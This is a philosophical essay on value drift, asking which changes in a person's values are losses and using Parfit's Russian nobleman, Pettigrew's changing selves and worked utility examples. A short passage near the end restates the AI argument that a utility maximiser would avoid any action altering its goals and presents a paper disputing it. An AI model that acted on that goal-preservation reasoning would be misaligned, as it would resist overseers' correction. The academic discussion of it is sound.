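# Which changes in a person's values are losses: ends, means, weak preferences and endorsement

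## What value drift is and what may be lost by it

Value drift is a change in what a person values. Someone who gave a tenth of her income to famine relief at twenty-five may care mostly about her garden at fifty, and someone who despised sport may come to plan his weekends around it. Most people go through such changes, and they mourn some, welcome others and fail to notice many. The philosophical question is which of these changes are losses, and what is lost. It is also a practical question, because a person who expects her values to change may wonder whether to resist, or whether to restrict what her future self can do.

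The term "value drift" is recent. Marisa Jurczyk interviewed eighteen members of the effective altruism movement, which asks people to use evidence and reason in deciding how to do good, about their experience of it. As far as she could tell, the term began among online "rationalist" writers on AI safety, and nobody outside the rationalist and effective altruism communities used it. The subject is much older, and philosophers and economists have mostly discussed it as preference change.

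### Values and preferences

A value is something a person cares about and treats as a reason for acting. A preference is a disposition to favour one thing over another, whether or not the person thinks it worth favouring. Values also differ from preferences partly in their stability. Svavarsdóttir (2020) treats valuing as an attitude that grounds habits of attention and deliberation, along with emotional and motivational dispositions that are stable across time and circumstances. On this view, someone who became keen on pottery a few days ago does not yet value it, so losing that interest would not be the loss of a value.

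The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a fuller account of valuing. To value opera for more than its usefulness, a person must believe that opera is worthwhile, be prone to emotions about it (gloom at a cancelled performance, say), experience those emotions as fitting, and treat facts about opera as reasons when deciding how to spend her time. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, accepts most of this but denies that the belief is necessary. His example is Rafael, who thinks that athletes earn too much and spectators waste their time. Rafael is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and gets caught up in it. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the players, is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and feels no shame about any of this, yet he still doesn't think following football is a worthy pursuit. One could insist that he must implicitly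 believe it is, but Kubala replies that the only grounds for crediting him with the belief would be his emotions and motives, so those would come first in the explanation anyway.

Rafael's is a case of value drift in which a person gains a value with no argument, no decision and no change of opinion about its worth. Jurczyk takes values to be what individuals perceive as important, concludes that people must think their own values good, and infers that a change for the worse will be hard to notice in oneself. If a case like Rafael's is possible, "must" is too strong. But most people do think well of most of what they value, and that is enough to make them poor judges of whether their own values have changed for the worse.

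### Broad and narrow senses

Marisa Jurczyk (2019), in *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, distinguishes two senses of value drift. The broad sense is any change in values. The narrow sense, which she takes from a forum post by Joey Savoie, is becoming less motivated to do altruistic things over time. She thought the narrow kind was almost certainly bad on balance and was unsure about the broad kind. A commenter called Larks showed how much the broad sense covers by listing different causes of change. A person may think hard, find that two of her values conflict and put one of them first. Her values may also change because of a head injury or years of propaganda, or because she has half-noticed that an opinion carries status. Larks suspects that honest reflection is rare and that most changes that look like it are really propaganda or status-seeking, but has no data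 to support this impression.

The broad, neutral sense is better for asking which changes are losses, because the narrow sense comes close to answering the question by definition. In practice, the narrow sense also tends to track whether somebody has left a community. Fifteen of the eighteen people Jurczyk interviewed said that losing their connection with the effective altruism community would lead them to stop being effective altruists. The ways of losing it included losing a job, moving to a town with no local group and falling out with other members, none of which is in itself a change in what a person cares about. She puts the base rate of drift at about 40 to 50 per cent over five years, relying on Savoie's count and a community survey, but it is safer to read that as a figure about involvement. Sometimes a person may even leave because the movement's values have changed while their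 own have not. *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay* mentions interviewees who said they might quit if the movement's values changed.

More helpfully, Jurczyk distinguishes hierarchical drift, in which a person keeps all her values but reorders them, from transformative drift, in which she loses or gains a value. One interviewee described a hierarchical change: caring about effective altruism hardly less than before, but about health and sanity "a lot more". The interviewee considered this a good thing. The two types differ little when a value sinks so low in a person's ordering that it never affects her decisions.

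She also separates abstract values, such as happiness, from concrete ones, such as animal welfare or global health. Nine of her interviewees had switched causes while staying in the movement. She compares them with the "moral exemplars" whom Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed for *Some Do Care*, people who kept wanting to help others but changed their minds about how. Her sample was small and skewed heavily towards committed members, so it is weak evidence of how common these changes are.

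### Changes that only look like drift

A change of belief can pass for a change of values. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may stop bothering once she doubts the connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on preferences, uses this case to separate changes that follow from new beliefs from changes in a person's basic evaluations. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey built a model that makes the separation exact. Let u(w) be how good the person finds each complete way w that the world might be, and let P stand for her degrees of belief. How much she wants a prospect X is the average of u over the worlds in which X is true, weighted by how likely each is given X:

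U(X) = Σ u(w) · P(w | X)

A change in her values would be a change in u, whereas learning something changes only P. Suppose she scores healthy teeth at 10 and cavities at 0, and believes that fluoride raises her chance of healthy teeth from 60 to 90 per cent. Fluoride toothpaste is then worth 9 to her and ordinary toothpaste 6. If she stops believing that fluoride helps, both are worth 6 and she no longer prefers the fluoride toothpaste, though she cares about her teeth as much as before.

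Other changes that begin with news are different. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, describe an outgoing person who loses the taste for company after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. Nothing in the letter was a reason to stop liking parties, given what this person had wanted until then. In Jeffrey's terms, the letter changed u as well as P. So we have to ask whether the new belief, together with what the person already cared about, justifies the new preference, and not only whether they learned something.

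Some economists have doubted that basic preferences change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changing prices and incomes, can explain addiction, advertising and fashion. If that held everywhere, all value drift would be only apparent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to think otherwise, including that behaviour shifts with hormones and age, that people can observe the change in themselves, and that refining a taste would make no sense if tastes never changed. Strohmaier and Messerli add that finding a stable-preference model for some behaviour does not show that the model is true.

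A change in circumstances can also be mistaken for a change in values. The forum discussion of *Against value drift* centres on a rival description, "incentive drift". On this view, people who abandon altruistic work wanted much the same things all along, including power, survival and prestige, and merely found that altruism had stopped supplying them. One commenter replied that Ignaz Semmelweis, Irena Sendler and Sophie Scholl defied the people around them with little hope of gain, and pointed out that anyone can invent a hidden preference to fit any behaviour after the fact. The reply also counts against Stigler and Becker. A modest version of the incentive account is still plausible for many cases. Jurczyk imagines valuing frugality for the sake of charity until her best friends propose an expensive trip. Friendship and adventure temporarily displace frugality, which may well return afterwards.

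A person's behaviour can also change while her values stay intact. Jurczyk calls this "lifestyle drift", Darius Meissner's term for changes in a person's life that make her values hard to carry out. A man who gives up volunteering to nurse a sick child need not care any less about the people he used to help. But behaviour also affects values. Jurczyk notes that a person who volunteers only to meet a school requirement becomes more likely to think she cares about the cause. Ten of Jurczyk's interviewees mentioned taking part in the movement's activities, and most of them seemed to think this helped keep their values in place. Lifestyle drift that lasts long enough may therefore become value drift.

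The *Against value drift* discussion includes a case that is hard to classify. A commenter living in the San Francisco Bay Area had seen extreme inequality so often that it frustrated them less, and they worried about coming to care less. The feeling had faded without the commenter reconsidering anything. Another participant replied that the commenter's values were the same and only their expression had changed, because someone whose values had really changed would not be worried.

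That answer is too quick, because on Scheffler's account valuing has several parts, which need not fade together. The commenter still seems to believe that inequality is bad, but has clearly become less susceptible to emotion about it. The worry is evidence that something remains, perhaps a wish to go on caring, but not that everything does. Kubala discusses Rafael, who may have valued only the buzz of the tournament, and suggests checking whether he still follows football when it is over. Similarly, if the commenter moved away and the frustration came back, the surroundings were dulling it. If it never came back, and the commenter also gave less and less to the poor, it would be hard to say that the value was still intact.

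### Four things that may be lost

When a value really has faded, the person may be worse off. Many people think that satisfying someone's preferences helps to make her life go well. This view assumes that some standard separates the preferences that bear on well-being from those that do not, an assumption discussed in the volume that contains Voorhoeve (2006), *Preference change and interpersonal comparisons of welfare*. Without such a standard, it is hard to say whether a change of preferences makes a life better or worse. For example, a woman loses a source of joy when she stops caring about music, but a man may be better off if he no longer longs for a career he was never going to have.

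When a person's values change, other people may lose the help she would have given them. Jurczyk's main practical concern is that someone who stops being altruistic may do far less good over her lifetime than she otherwise would have. The loss falls on strangers who never hear of it, and it does not depend on how she feels. She can prevent some of it in advance. If she pays into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, at thirty and no longer cares at forty, charities still receive what she put in.

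Her outlook may still have become worse. A man who no longer minds cruelty sees less of what matters than he used to, even if he is happy and never had a chance to prevent any. A change for the worse is corruption when the changed person may not see it as such. Calling an outlook worse means judging it by some set of values, and whether those should be the earlier self's, the later self's or someone else's is a large, separate question.

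The remaining possible loss is the person's continuity with her earlier self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit held that a person is a succession of overlapping selves, bound together to varying degrees by memory, physical continuity and likeness of character and interests. If so, a deep change of values weakens the tie between earlier and later selves even when the change is an improvement, as when a thief reforms. But the participant in the exchange about inequality who denied that anything had changed also thought it a mistake to identify with one's values at all. Someone who shares the second view will count only the other three losses.

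### Ana and her six values

Ana, an invented person, has values that differ in ways that might bear on these losses. She cares about her sister's welfare. She gives to charity because she cares about strangers' welfare, and she saves money so that she can help when someone needs it. She likes a window seat on trains and enjoys football with her friends. She also craves admiration but wishes she did not.

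These are six values in a loose sense, but strictly the window seat is only a preference and the craving is a doubtful case. The craving moves Ana, but her delight at a compliment embarrasses her, so she does not meet Scheffler's condition that the emotions should seem fitting.

Ana may hold each of these values as an end or as a means. A final value, which some writers call a terminal value, is something a person values for its own sake. An instrumental value is something she values because it leads to something else she values. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, locates the difference in the will. On this account, valuing a thing for the sake of something else means adopting certain reasons because one wants the first to contribute to the second. Ana has reasons of this sort for saving, but not for looking after her sister.

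Preferences also differ in how much they count against a person's other concerns. Ana will give up the window seat to anyone who asks, but very little would make her give up on her sister. A weakly held preference, like hers for the window seat, is different from the "weak preference" of decision theory, which means "at least as good as".

We can also ask whether Ana endorses her craving for admiration, meaning whether she stands behind it on reflection. Her wish not to have the craving is a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. Philosophers disagree about what endorsement requires, but on most accounts Ana disowns the craving.

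| What Ana cares about | End or means | Strength | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister's welfare | End | Strong | She endorses it |
| Helping strangers through charity | End | Strong | She endorses it |
| Saving money | Means | Strong | She endorses it |
| A window seat | End | Weak | She has no quarrel with it |
| Football with friends | End | Moderate | She endorses it |
| Admiration | End | Strong | She disowns it |

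An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Saving is a means, yet it matters a great deal when Ana makes plans, while the window seat is an end that hardly matters to her. Her craving for admiration may be as strong as her concern for strangers, but she would get rid of it if she could. If she started flattering her manager to win praise, and disliked herself for it, she would disown a means as well. Football raises a question that the table does not cover. Ana wants to play because she enjoys it, and it is not obvious that she now has any preference about whether she plays in a future where she no longer enjoys it.

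## Whose standpoint decides whether a change is a loss

Suppose Ana's concern for strangers fades. At thirty she gives much of her salary to charity, and at fifty she spends it on her house and her holidays without regret. The younger Ana would call this change a loss if she could see it coming, while the older Ana might think that she used to be too hard on herself. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the change is a loss, because they judge it by different values.

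A standpoint is the set of values by which someone judges a change. The obvious candidates are the earlier self's values and the later self's. One could also judge from the standpoint of Ana's whole life, which counts what she cares about at every age. Another option is an independent standard, such as how much strangers' welfare really matters, whatever Ana thinks of it.

### Judging by the earlier values

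The earlier self's complaint can be put as a number. A utility function gives each outcome a score by some set of values. Let U0 be Ana's earlier utility function and U1 her later one. By her earlier values, the change costs

L = U0(plan chosen under U0) − U0(plan chosen under U1)

The formula compares what Ana would have done if her values had stayed the same with what she does after they change, and it scores both by U0, the values she started with.

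Suppose a person has two plans for her money. Plan A yields 10 units of charity and 4 of comfort, and plan B yields 3 of charity and 9 of comfort. At first she gives charity a weight of 0.8 and comfort a weight of 0.2. Later she gives charity 0.2 and comfort 0.8.

| | Charity | Comfort | Score by earlier values | Score by later values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Plan B | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

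The earlier Ana would choose plan A and the later Ana chooses plan B, so L is 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6. By the later values, the same switch from A to B is a gain of 7.8 − 5.2 = 2.6. The loss and the gain need not be on a common scale, so subtracting one from the other does not establish a net loss of 2. Doubling every score under U1, for example, would leave all of the later Ana's choices the same but turn her gain of 2.6 into 5.2.

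L can never be negative, because the plan that Ana chooses under U0 is the best one available by U0. By her earlier values, then, a change of values is never an improvement. Her later values have the opposite bias, since the plan she chooses under U1 is the best by U1. So a positive L does not show that a change is bad. A thief who reforms has a positive L too, because by his old values he has given up a good living. L is still useful to someone deciding how hard to resist a change she already thinks is bad, because it gives her an idea of how much is at stake.

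L is also zero for any change that doesn't alter Ana's choice of plan. She prefers plan A as long as the weight on charity is above 5/12 (about 0.42), so her concern for strangers could fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and L would still be zero, even though she would care much less about them. If Ana had more plans to choose from, L would reflect smaller shifts. But it would still measure the help that strangers miss out on better than it measures any coarsening of her outlook.

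### Judging by the later values

The later self's view has a claim to count because she lives with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) starts from his own long indecision about adopting a child. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, a prospect he dislikes given his present values. But he has seen other people become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with friends, without liking their friends any less. If he went only by his present values, he might turn down a life that would suit him well once he was living it.

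However, a person's approval after the event may count for little. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for "nudges", policies that steer people towards a choice without forcing them. A nudge passes if it is good for people as judged by themselves. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later worried that a person nudged towards an experience that changes her values will approve of the nudge afterwards, but only because it changed the values by which she judges it.

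Pettigrew's example of Deborah illustrates the same problem. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that child and will not wish she had had a different one. Her later self would be glad of the decision, and there would be nothing wrong with her love, but that love seems a bad reason not to wait.

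In other cases the later self disapproves whatever the person chooses. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. She can't defer to her later self, because her decision determines which later self she will have.

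One could instead judge each part of a life by the values the person holds at the time. This gives a strange answer in the case of Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her as she is. The police job would frustrate her unless it changed her values, which she expects it to do. Pettigrew supposes that police work would fit her changed values very slightly better than conservation would fit her present ones. On this rule she should join the police and accept the change in her values for a tiny improvement in fit.

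Someone who could choose her future values freely would do even better by wanting less. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong compares two agents, writing V_t for an agent's values at time t and s_t for the state of the world at that time. The first agent judges the whole future by its present values, V_t0, so it tries to maximise the expected total of V_t0(s_t). The second judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it tries to maximise the expected total of V_t(s_t). The commenter points out that the second agent would want to give itself very easy goals immediately. By the second agent's measure, Ana could improve her life enormously by coming to care about nothing except window seats.

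### Parfit's argument against counting the whole life

Judging a change from the standpoint of the whole life avoids siding with the earlier or the later self. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) begins with the praise we might give a man after his death, that he had always acted so as best to coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Such prudence seems admirable when the desires are for food, rest or a comfortable old age, but it is less clear that it makes sense when a person's ideals change.

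Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues in section 60 that it does not. His target is the Self-interest Theory, on which the rational thing for a person to do is whatever would make his own life go best for him. On one version, this means fulfilling his desires over his whole life. The argument has four premises:

1. On this theory, a person should give equal weight to all his present and future desires.
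2. Some of his future desires will rest on ideals that he now rejects.
3. He can give these desires equal weight only if he treats his ideals as mere preferences.
4. If he thinks that ideals can be more or less justified, he must give priority to those he now thinks better justified.

Parfit concludes that the theory is wrong about desires that rest on ideals. For these desires he prefers the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what they value when they act.

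He takes his example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. He believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. According to Nagel, the young man might be so convinced that these future values are worthless that he gives them no weight in deciding what to do now. Or he might treat his present and future values alike as preferences, on the principle that people should live however they choose, and so take care not to ruin his chances of becoming respectable later.

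Under the Self-interest Theory, the young man should not sign petitions or join political movements if these might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless weighing both sets of values impartially favours doing so. He may count his future values for less if he is unsure that he will come to have them, but not because he finds them contemptible. Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational.

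Parfit supports the fourth premise by comparing ideals with beliefs. A person cannot honestly say that something is true but that he does not now believe it, though he can honestly say that it is true but that he used not to believe it, or may one day stop. In the same way, the young man can admit that his ideals will change without giving them up in advance. He wants to act on the ideals that are valid at all times, and the best he can do is act on those he now believes to be valid.

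If someone expects to grow wiser, it seems that he should give his future ideals more weight than his present ones. Parfit replies that if this person can predict a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind. This reply works only for changes he can predict in detail. Someone who trusts that she will be wiser at fifty, but doesn't know what about, still has a reason to keep her options open.

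A person may instead expect his values to be corrupted. Parfit notes that people commonly lose their ideals, and that many poets make worse and worse selections from their own work in successive editions. Someone who thought his judgement was declining should give more weight to what he used to value. But if he thinks this, he still believes what he used to believe, even if he cares about it less. Parfit sees no general reason to expect improvement rather than decline, and considers whether equal weights might be a fair compromise.

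There is also a sceptical argument for equal weights. The young man's certainty looks arrogant, since he has no particular reason to think he is more likely to be right at twenty-five than at forty-five. Parfit takes this seriously, but says the same doubt must extend to other people. If the young man has no reason to trust his present judgement above his later judgement, he also has no reason to trust it above the judgement of others who are just as likely to be right. He would then have to give equal weight to the ideals of all of them, which goes far beyond prudence. If he may favour his own ideals over theirs, he may also favour his present ideals over his future ones. Parfit admits to being pulled both ways by the argument, but thinks the whole life is the wrong unit in either case.

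The argument covers only desires that depend on a judgement about what is worth wanting. People also drop desires without deciding that the object was less worthwhile than they had thought, and these cases need separate treatment. One may also doubt whether the deciding self should have such authority. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes how rational choice theory models a person as a sequence of "timeslices", which may have different preferences, and suggests that this makes it less appealing to privilege the timeslice that makes the choice. The objection would be fair if Parfit's only reason were that the present self is in charge, but he argues in section 60 that a person has to judge which ideals are justified and can only use the judgement he has.

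But whichever self is deciding has this authority. The young man may rationally refuse to plan for a respectable middle age, and at forty-five he may just as rationally regret the petitions. So Parfit has shown at most that neither self can settle whether the change is a loss by counting the years spent with each set of values. Parfit has not shown that the earlier self is right to call it a loss.

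### The Nineteenth Century Russian

Parfit's best-known case of someone resisting his own future values is the Nineteenth Century Russian. A young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years, and he means to give them to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

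Parfit thinks it would be natural for the Russian's wife to feel that he cannot release her from her promise. This is odd, because normally the person who receives a promise can waive it as long as he is in his right mind. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked you to keep from him is different, because addiction clouds his judgement, while the Russian is thinking clearly. So his wife can think she is still bound only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She loves the young man she married, and may feel that giving in would betray him.

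Much of the case's force comes from the young man's ideals. Suppose he had planned to spend his inheritance on persecuting a religious minority, and had bound his wife in the same way. In middle age, he finds the plan monstrous. The break between the two selves is as deep as before and the promise is as solemn, yet hardly anyone would want her to hold him to it. If so, we side with the young socialist because we think giving land to poor peasants is better than keeping it, not because he is the earlier self.

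Pettigrew gives a less dramatic example, which he relates to Parfit's. Fernando's pension scheme lets him commit irrevocably to giving 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to opt in now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Few people would call a father corrupt for wanting to provide for his children, so it is much harder than in Parfit's case to say whether the young Fernando should bind the old one.

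### Appealing to an independent standard

Both versions of the Russian's story suggest that we judge changes of value partly by what the values are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes value-based theories of reasons, on which the ends a person has reason to pursue depend on what is independently valuable, not on what she wants. It gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. If he lost that desire, L might be enormous, since by his old values he would have lost everything, but on a value-based theory he would have lost nothing worth having.

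Unlike the values of the earlier or later self, an independent standard can therefore count some changes as improvements and others as corruption, whatever the person thinks of them before or after. It also explains why Nagel's young man might resist his future values without simply being stubborn. He may think that a life of risk and strong emotion really is better than a secure one, not just that he prefers it now.

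The independent standard is hard to identify. The young man and his older self each have only their own judgement to go on, and each will say that the standard agrees with him. Looking at how the change came about may help, though that needs tests of its own. Some people would rather agree on a standard than discover one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it unclear what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned with someone whose preferences change. They propose that such systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. The resulting standard would not depend on any one person's preferences, but it would still depend on the preferences of the people who negotiate it.

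Even a standard that everyone accepted might not rank all values. For years Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, wanted to be a musician and to explore the emotional side of life. She no longer values any of that, and wants to study particle physics. Music and physics are both worth a life's work, and a sensible standard might not rank either above the other. If Blandine has lost something, it must be something else, perhaps some of her well-being or her tie to the person she was.

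### Weighing the selves against one another

Pettigrew doubts that there is one true utility function for everyone to aim at, so he cannot use one to settle these cases. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he instead proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. To make a decision, he gives each self a weight, takes the weighted average of their utilities, and chooses the option with the highest expected score.

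In Ana's case, give her earlier self a weight of a and her later self 1 − a. The plans then score:

Plan A: 8.8a + 5.2(1 − a) = 5.2 + 3.6a

Plan B: 4.2a + 7.8(1 − a) = 7.8 − 3.6a

Plan A scores higher than plan B if a is more than about 0.36. With equal weights, plan A scores 7 and plan B scores 6, so Ana should stick with charity even though her later self would rather not. This approach is attractive for someone like Fernando because it counts both his earlier wish to help strangers and his later wish to help his children.

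It depends, though, on being able to compare one self's utilities with another's. Doubling all the later Ana's scores changes none of her choices, but with equal weights plan A then scores 9.6 and plan B 9.9, so a change of units alone reverses the verdict. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem and considers, among other methods, the Zero-One Rule, which sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. If plans A and B were the only outcomes, each plan would score 1 for one self and 0 for the other. Equal weights would then produce a tie, and any difference in the weights would decide the matter. He also discusses L. A. Paul's objection that people often do not know enough about their future utilities to use them in this way.

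Parfit's argument raises what I think is the main difficulty for Pettigrew's view. A woman who expects to become cruel would have to give her future taste for cruelty some weight in her plans today, as if it were a taste for warmer weather. Pettigrew could let her give that future self zero weight, but she would need a reason, and the obvious one is that cruelty is bad. She would then be judging her future values by her present ones, or by an independent standard, before doing any averaging. The method is most convincing when a person can respect all the values she is averaging, as Fernando probably can.

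### Whether rationality requires keeping one's goals

The earlier self might try to make her case without claiming that her values are better. She could argue that it is irrational for anyone who has a goal not to try to keep it, because she is less likely to achieve it once she stops caring about it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the AI version of this argument, in which a system that maximises a utility function would never choose an action if it could foresee that the action would alter that function.

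The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Their paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), is about superintelligent AI, but the argument applies to any agent with a goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it does not violate means-rationality by later failing to pursue it.

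Southan's example in the LessWrong discussion is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. There is no cake to eat on Monday, and that night she drops the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a slice. Because she no longer has the goal by then, she never fails to pursue a goal that she has.

One critic answered with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knowingly passes up something she needs to get it. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this objection. They accept that people are normally irrational if they deprive themselves of a means they will need, but make an exception when the means is the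 goal itself, because the failure comes only once the goal has gone. The critic replied that irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means, and that Marian fails to take them on the first day, while she still has the goal.

The critic seems right about Marian as most people would imagine her. If she would buy paint today for use tomorrow, it seems she should also take care today that she will still want to use it. But Southan grants that keeping a goal usually makes one more likely to achieve it. He claims only that dropping a goal is never in itself a failure of means-rationality, so it could still be a mistake of some other kind. He also allows that a person may have other reasons to keep a goal, for example that her life would go worse without it. So even if he is right, Ana may have reasons to protect her concern for strangers, and L still measures how much is lost, by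 her earlier values, when that concern fades.

Marian may want the wall to be blue tomorrow whether or not she still cares about it by then, in which case pressing the button is as sensible as buying the paint. Or she may want to paint it only for as long as she feels like painting, as Ana may want to play football only while she enjoys it. In that case Marian can let the wish go without giving up anything she wanted.

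## Desires that matter only while they last

Desires like Ana's for football are what Parfit, in section 59 of *Reasons and Persons*, describes as implicitly "conditional on their own persistence". The person wants the thing only if she still has the desire when the time comes. Parfit's example is wanting to swim later, when the moon rises. If the swimmer no longer feels like swimming at moonrise, she can stay on the beach without going against anything she wanted earlier, because she only wanted to swim then if she still felt like it.

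### Parfit's test

Parfit tests whether a desire is conditional in this way by asking the person who has it whether they would want it fulfilled even if they stopped having it. Suppose a man has spent fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a fund for its preservation. He says he wants Venice to survive, and to be one of its saviours, even if he later stops caring about either, so these desires are not conditional on his continuing to have them. The swimmer would answer no, so the swimmer's desire is conditional.

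Desires for one's own enjoyment usually fail the test. We want many things because we think getting them would satisfy us or missing them would distress us. Once the desire has gone, getting the thing would not satisfy us and missing it would not distress us, so it is natural not to want it for those reasons any more. Parfit claims this only for many such desires, not all.

Other desires have little to do with how the person will feel. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions, hopes and fears. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. Desires about what happens after one's death are even clearer cases. Someone who doesn't believe in an afterlife expects to have no desires after she dies, so she can hardly want Venice to survive her only on condition that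 she still wants it to. According to *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* (Bykvist 2003), preferences that express ideals also seem not to be conditional on their own persistence.

Ana's desire to play football fails the test. Her concern for her sister passes because she does not think it would be fine for her sister to fall ill as long as she herself had stopped caring by then. The test can also separate desires that look like a single value. Ana's wish for long lunches with her sister may last only as long as she enjoys them, but her wish for her sister to be well does not depend on the lunches.

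### Satisfied, frustrated or cancelled

Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. Shaw uses this case in *Desire and Satisfaction* (2019) to explain a puzzle raised by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley. On the standard view, a desire is satisfied if what the person wanted comes about, and frustrated otherwise. So Tom's desire to eat is satisfied when he eats without appetite, and would have been frustrated if he had gone to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley think both verdicts are plainly wrong.

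They propose that a desire has an object, which is what the person wants, and a condition, which has to be true for the desire to apply. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied if the object comes about and frustrated if it doesn't. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, just as a conditional bet is off if its condition is not met, and nobody wins or loses. In Parfit's class of desires, the condition is that the person still has the desire. An unconditional desire has a condition that is trivially true, so nothing can cancel it.

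| What happens | Ana still has the desire | Ana has lost the desire |
|---|---|---|
| She plays football | Satisfied | Cancelled |
| She doesn't play football | Frustrated | Cancelled |
| Her sister does well | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Her sister does badly | Frustrated | Frustrated |

It is easy to mistake an unconditional desire for a conditional one. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about McDaniel and Bradley's article, discusses someone who wants tea if there is sugar. This person probably just wants tea with sugar, and if the sugar has run out, the desire is frustrated. A stronger desire can also outweigh a weaker one without cancelling it. If Ana misses a football match because her sister needs her, she still minds missing it, which she wouldn't if she had lost interest in football.

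Shaw doubts that we need the category of cancelled desires. When we say that a desire was satisfied, we may mean that the thing wanted came about, or that the desire ended in the normal way, as hunger ends with eating. Tom's desire was satisfied only in the first sense, because it had gone by the time he ate. Shaw thinks the puzzle comes from confusing these two senses.

Shaw also points out that "wanted only while wanted" can't define Parfit's class, because it is true of everything anyone wants. If Ana didn't want her sister to do well, her sister's doing well would not be something Ana wanted. Shaw therefore suggests that a desire is conditional on its own persistence if it stops giving a reason for action once it is past, and unconditional if it goes on giving one. But Parfit leaves open whether a person has any reason to fulfil an unconditional desire that she no longer has, and this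 definition assumes that she does. It is better to keep to the test, which concerns a present desire. Ana, who cares about her sister now, wants her sister to do well even in a future in which Ana no longer cares about her.

### Desires that depend on being alive

Bernard Williams drew a different distinction that is easy to confuse with Parfit's. In his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case, about a woman bored with life after more than three hundred years, he separates desires a person has only on the assumption that she will be alive from "categorical" desires, which give her a reason to go on living. Someone who will be alive tomorrow wants to be warm and fed, but those desires may not give her a reason to want to be alive tomorrow, while wanting to finish a book or bring up a child may give her one.

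A desire can pass Parfit's test without being categorical. Ana may want never to live off her sister's money, even if she one day stops minding. But if she were dead the question would not arise, so this desire gives her no reason to stay alive. A desire can also be categorical and fail Parfit's test. A chess player may want to live another twenty years to play chess, but only because he assumes he will still love it. If he stops loving chess, his desire to play is cancelled, not frustrated. But if chess was all he had to live for, on Williams's view he has also lost his reason to go on living.

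### The poet who stopped wanting to write

Parfit's childhood ambition is a hard case for anyone who thinks that unconditional desires still give us reasons after we lose them. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, he wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He then lost the desire, though he hadn't decided that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. In section 61, he asks whether his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now that he has no wish to, and most people would say that it doesn't.

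One way to avoid the problem is to say that the boy's wish was conditional after all. *theorizing about desire* (2008) reports Liz Harman's suggestion that children who want to be firemen when they grow up often have unconditional desires that they haven't thought through, because they take it for granted that they will still want to be firemen. The post instead classes such desires as conditional, since that explains why a grown-up who never joined the fire brigade is no worse off for it. But if we call a desire conditional because its lapse did no harm, we can't explain the lack of harm by saying that the desire was conditional. Parfit also says that he had considered that he might change course and wanted to be a poet anyway.

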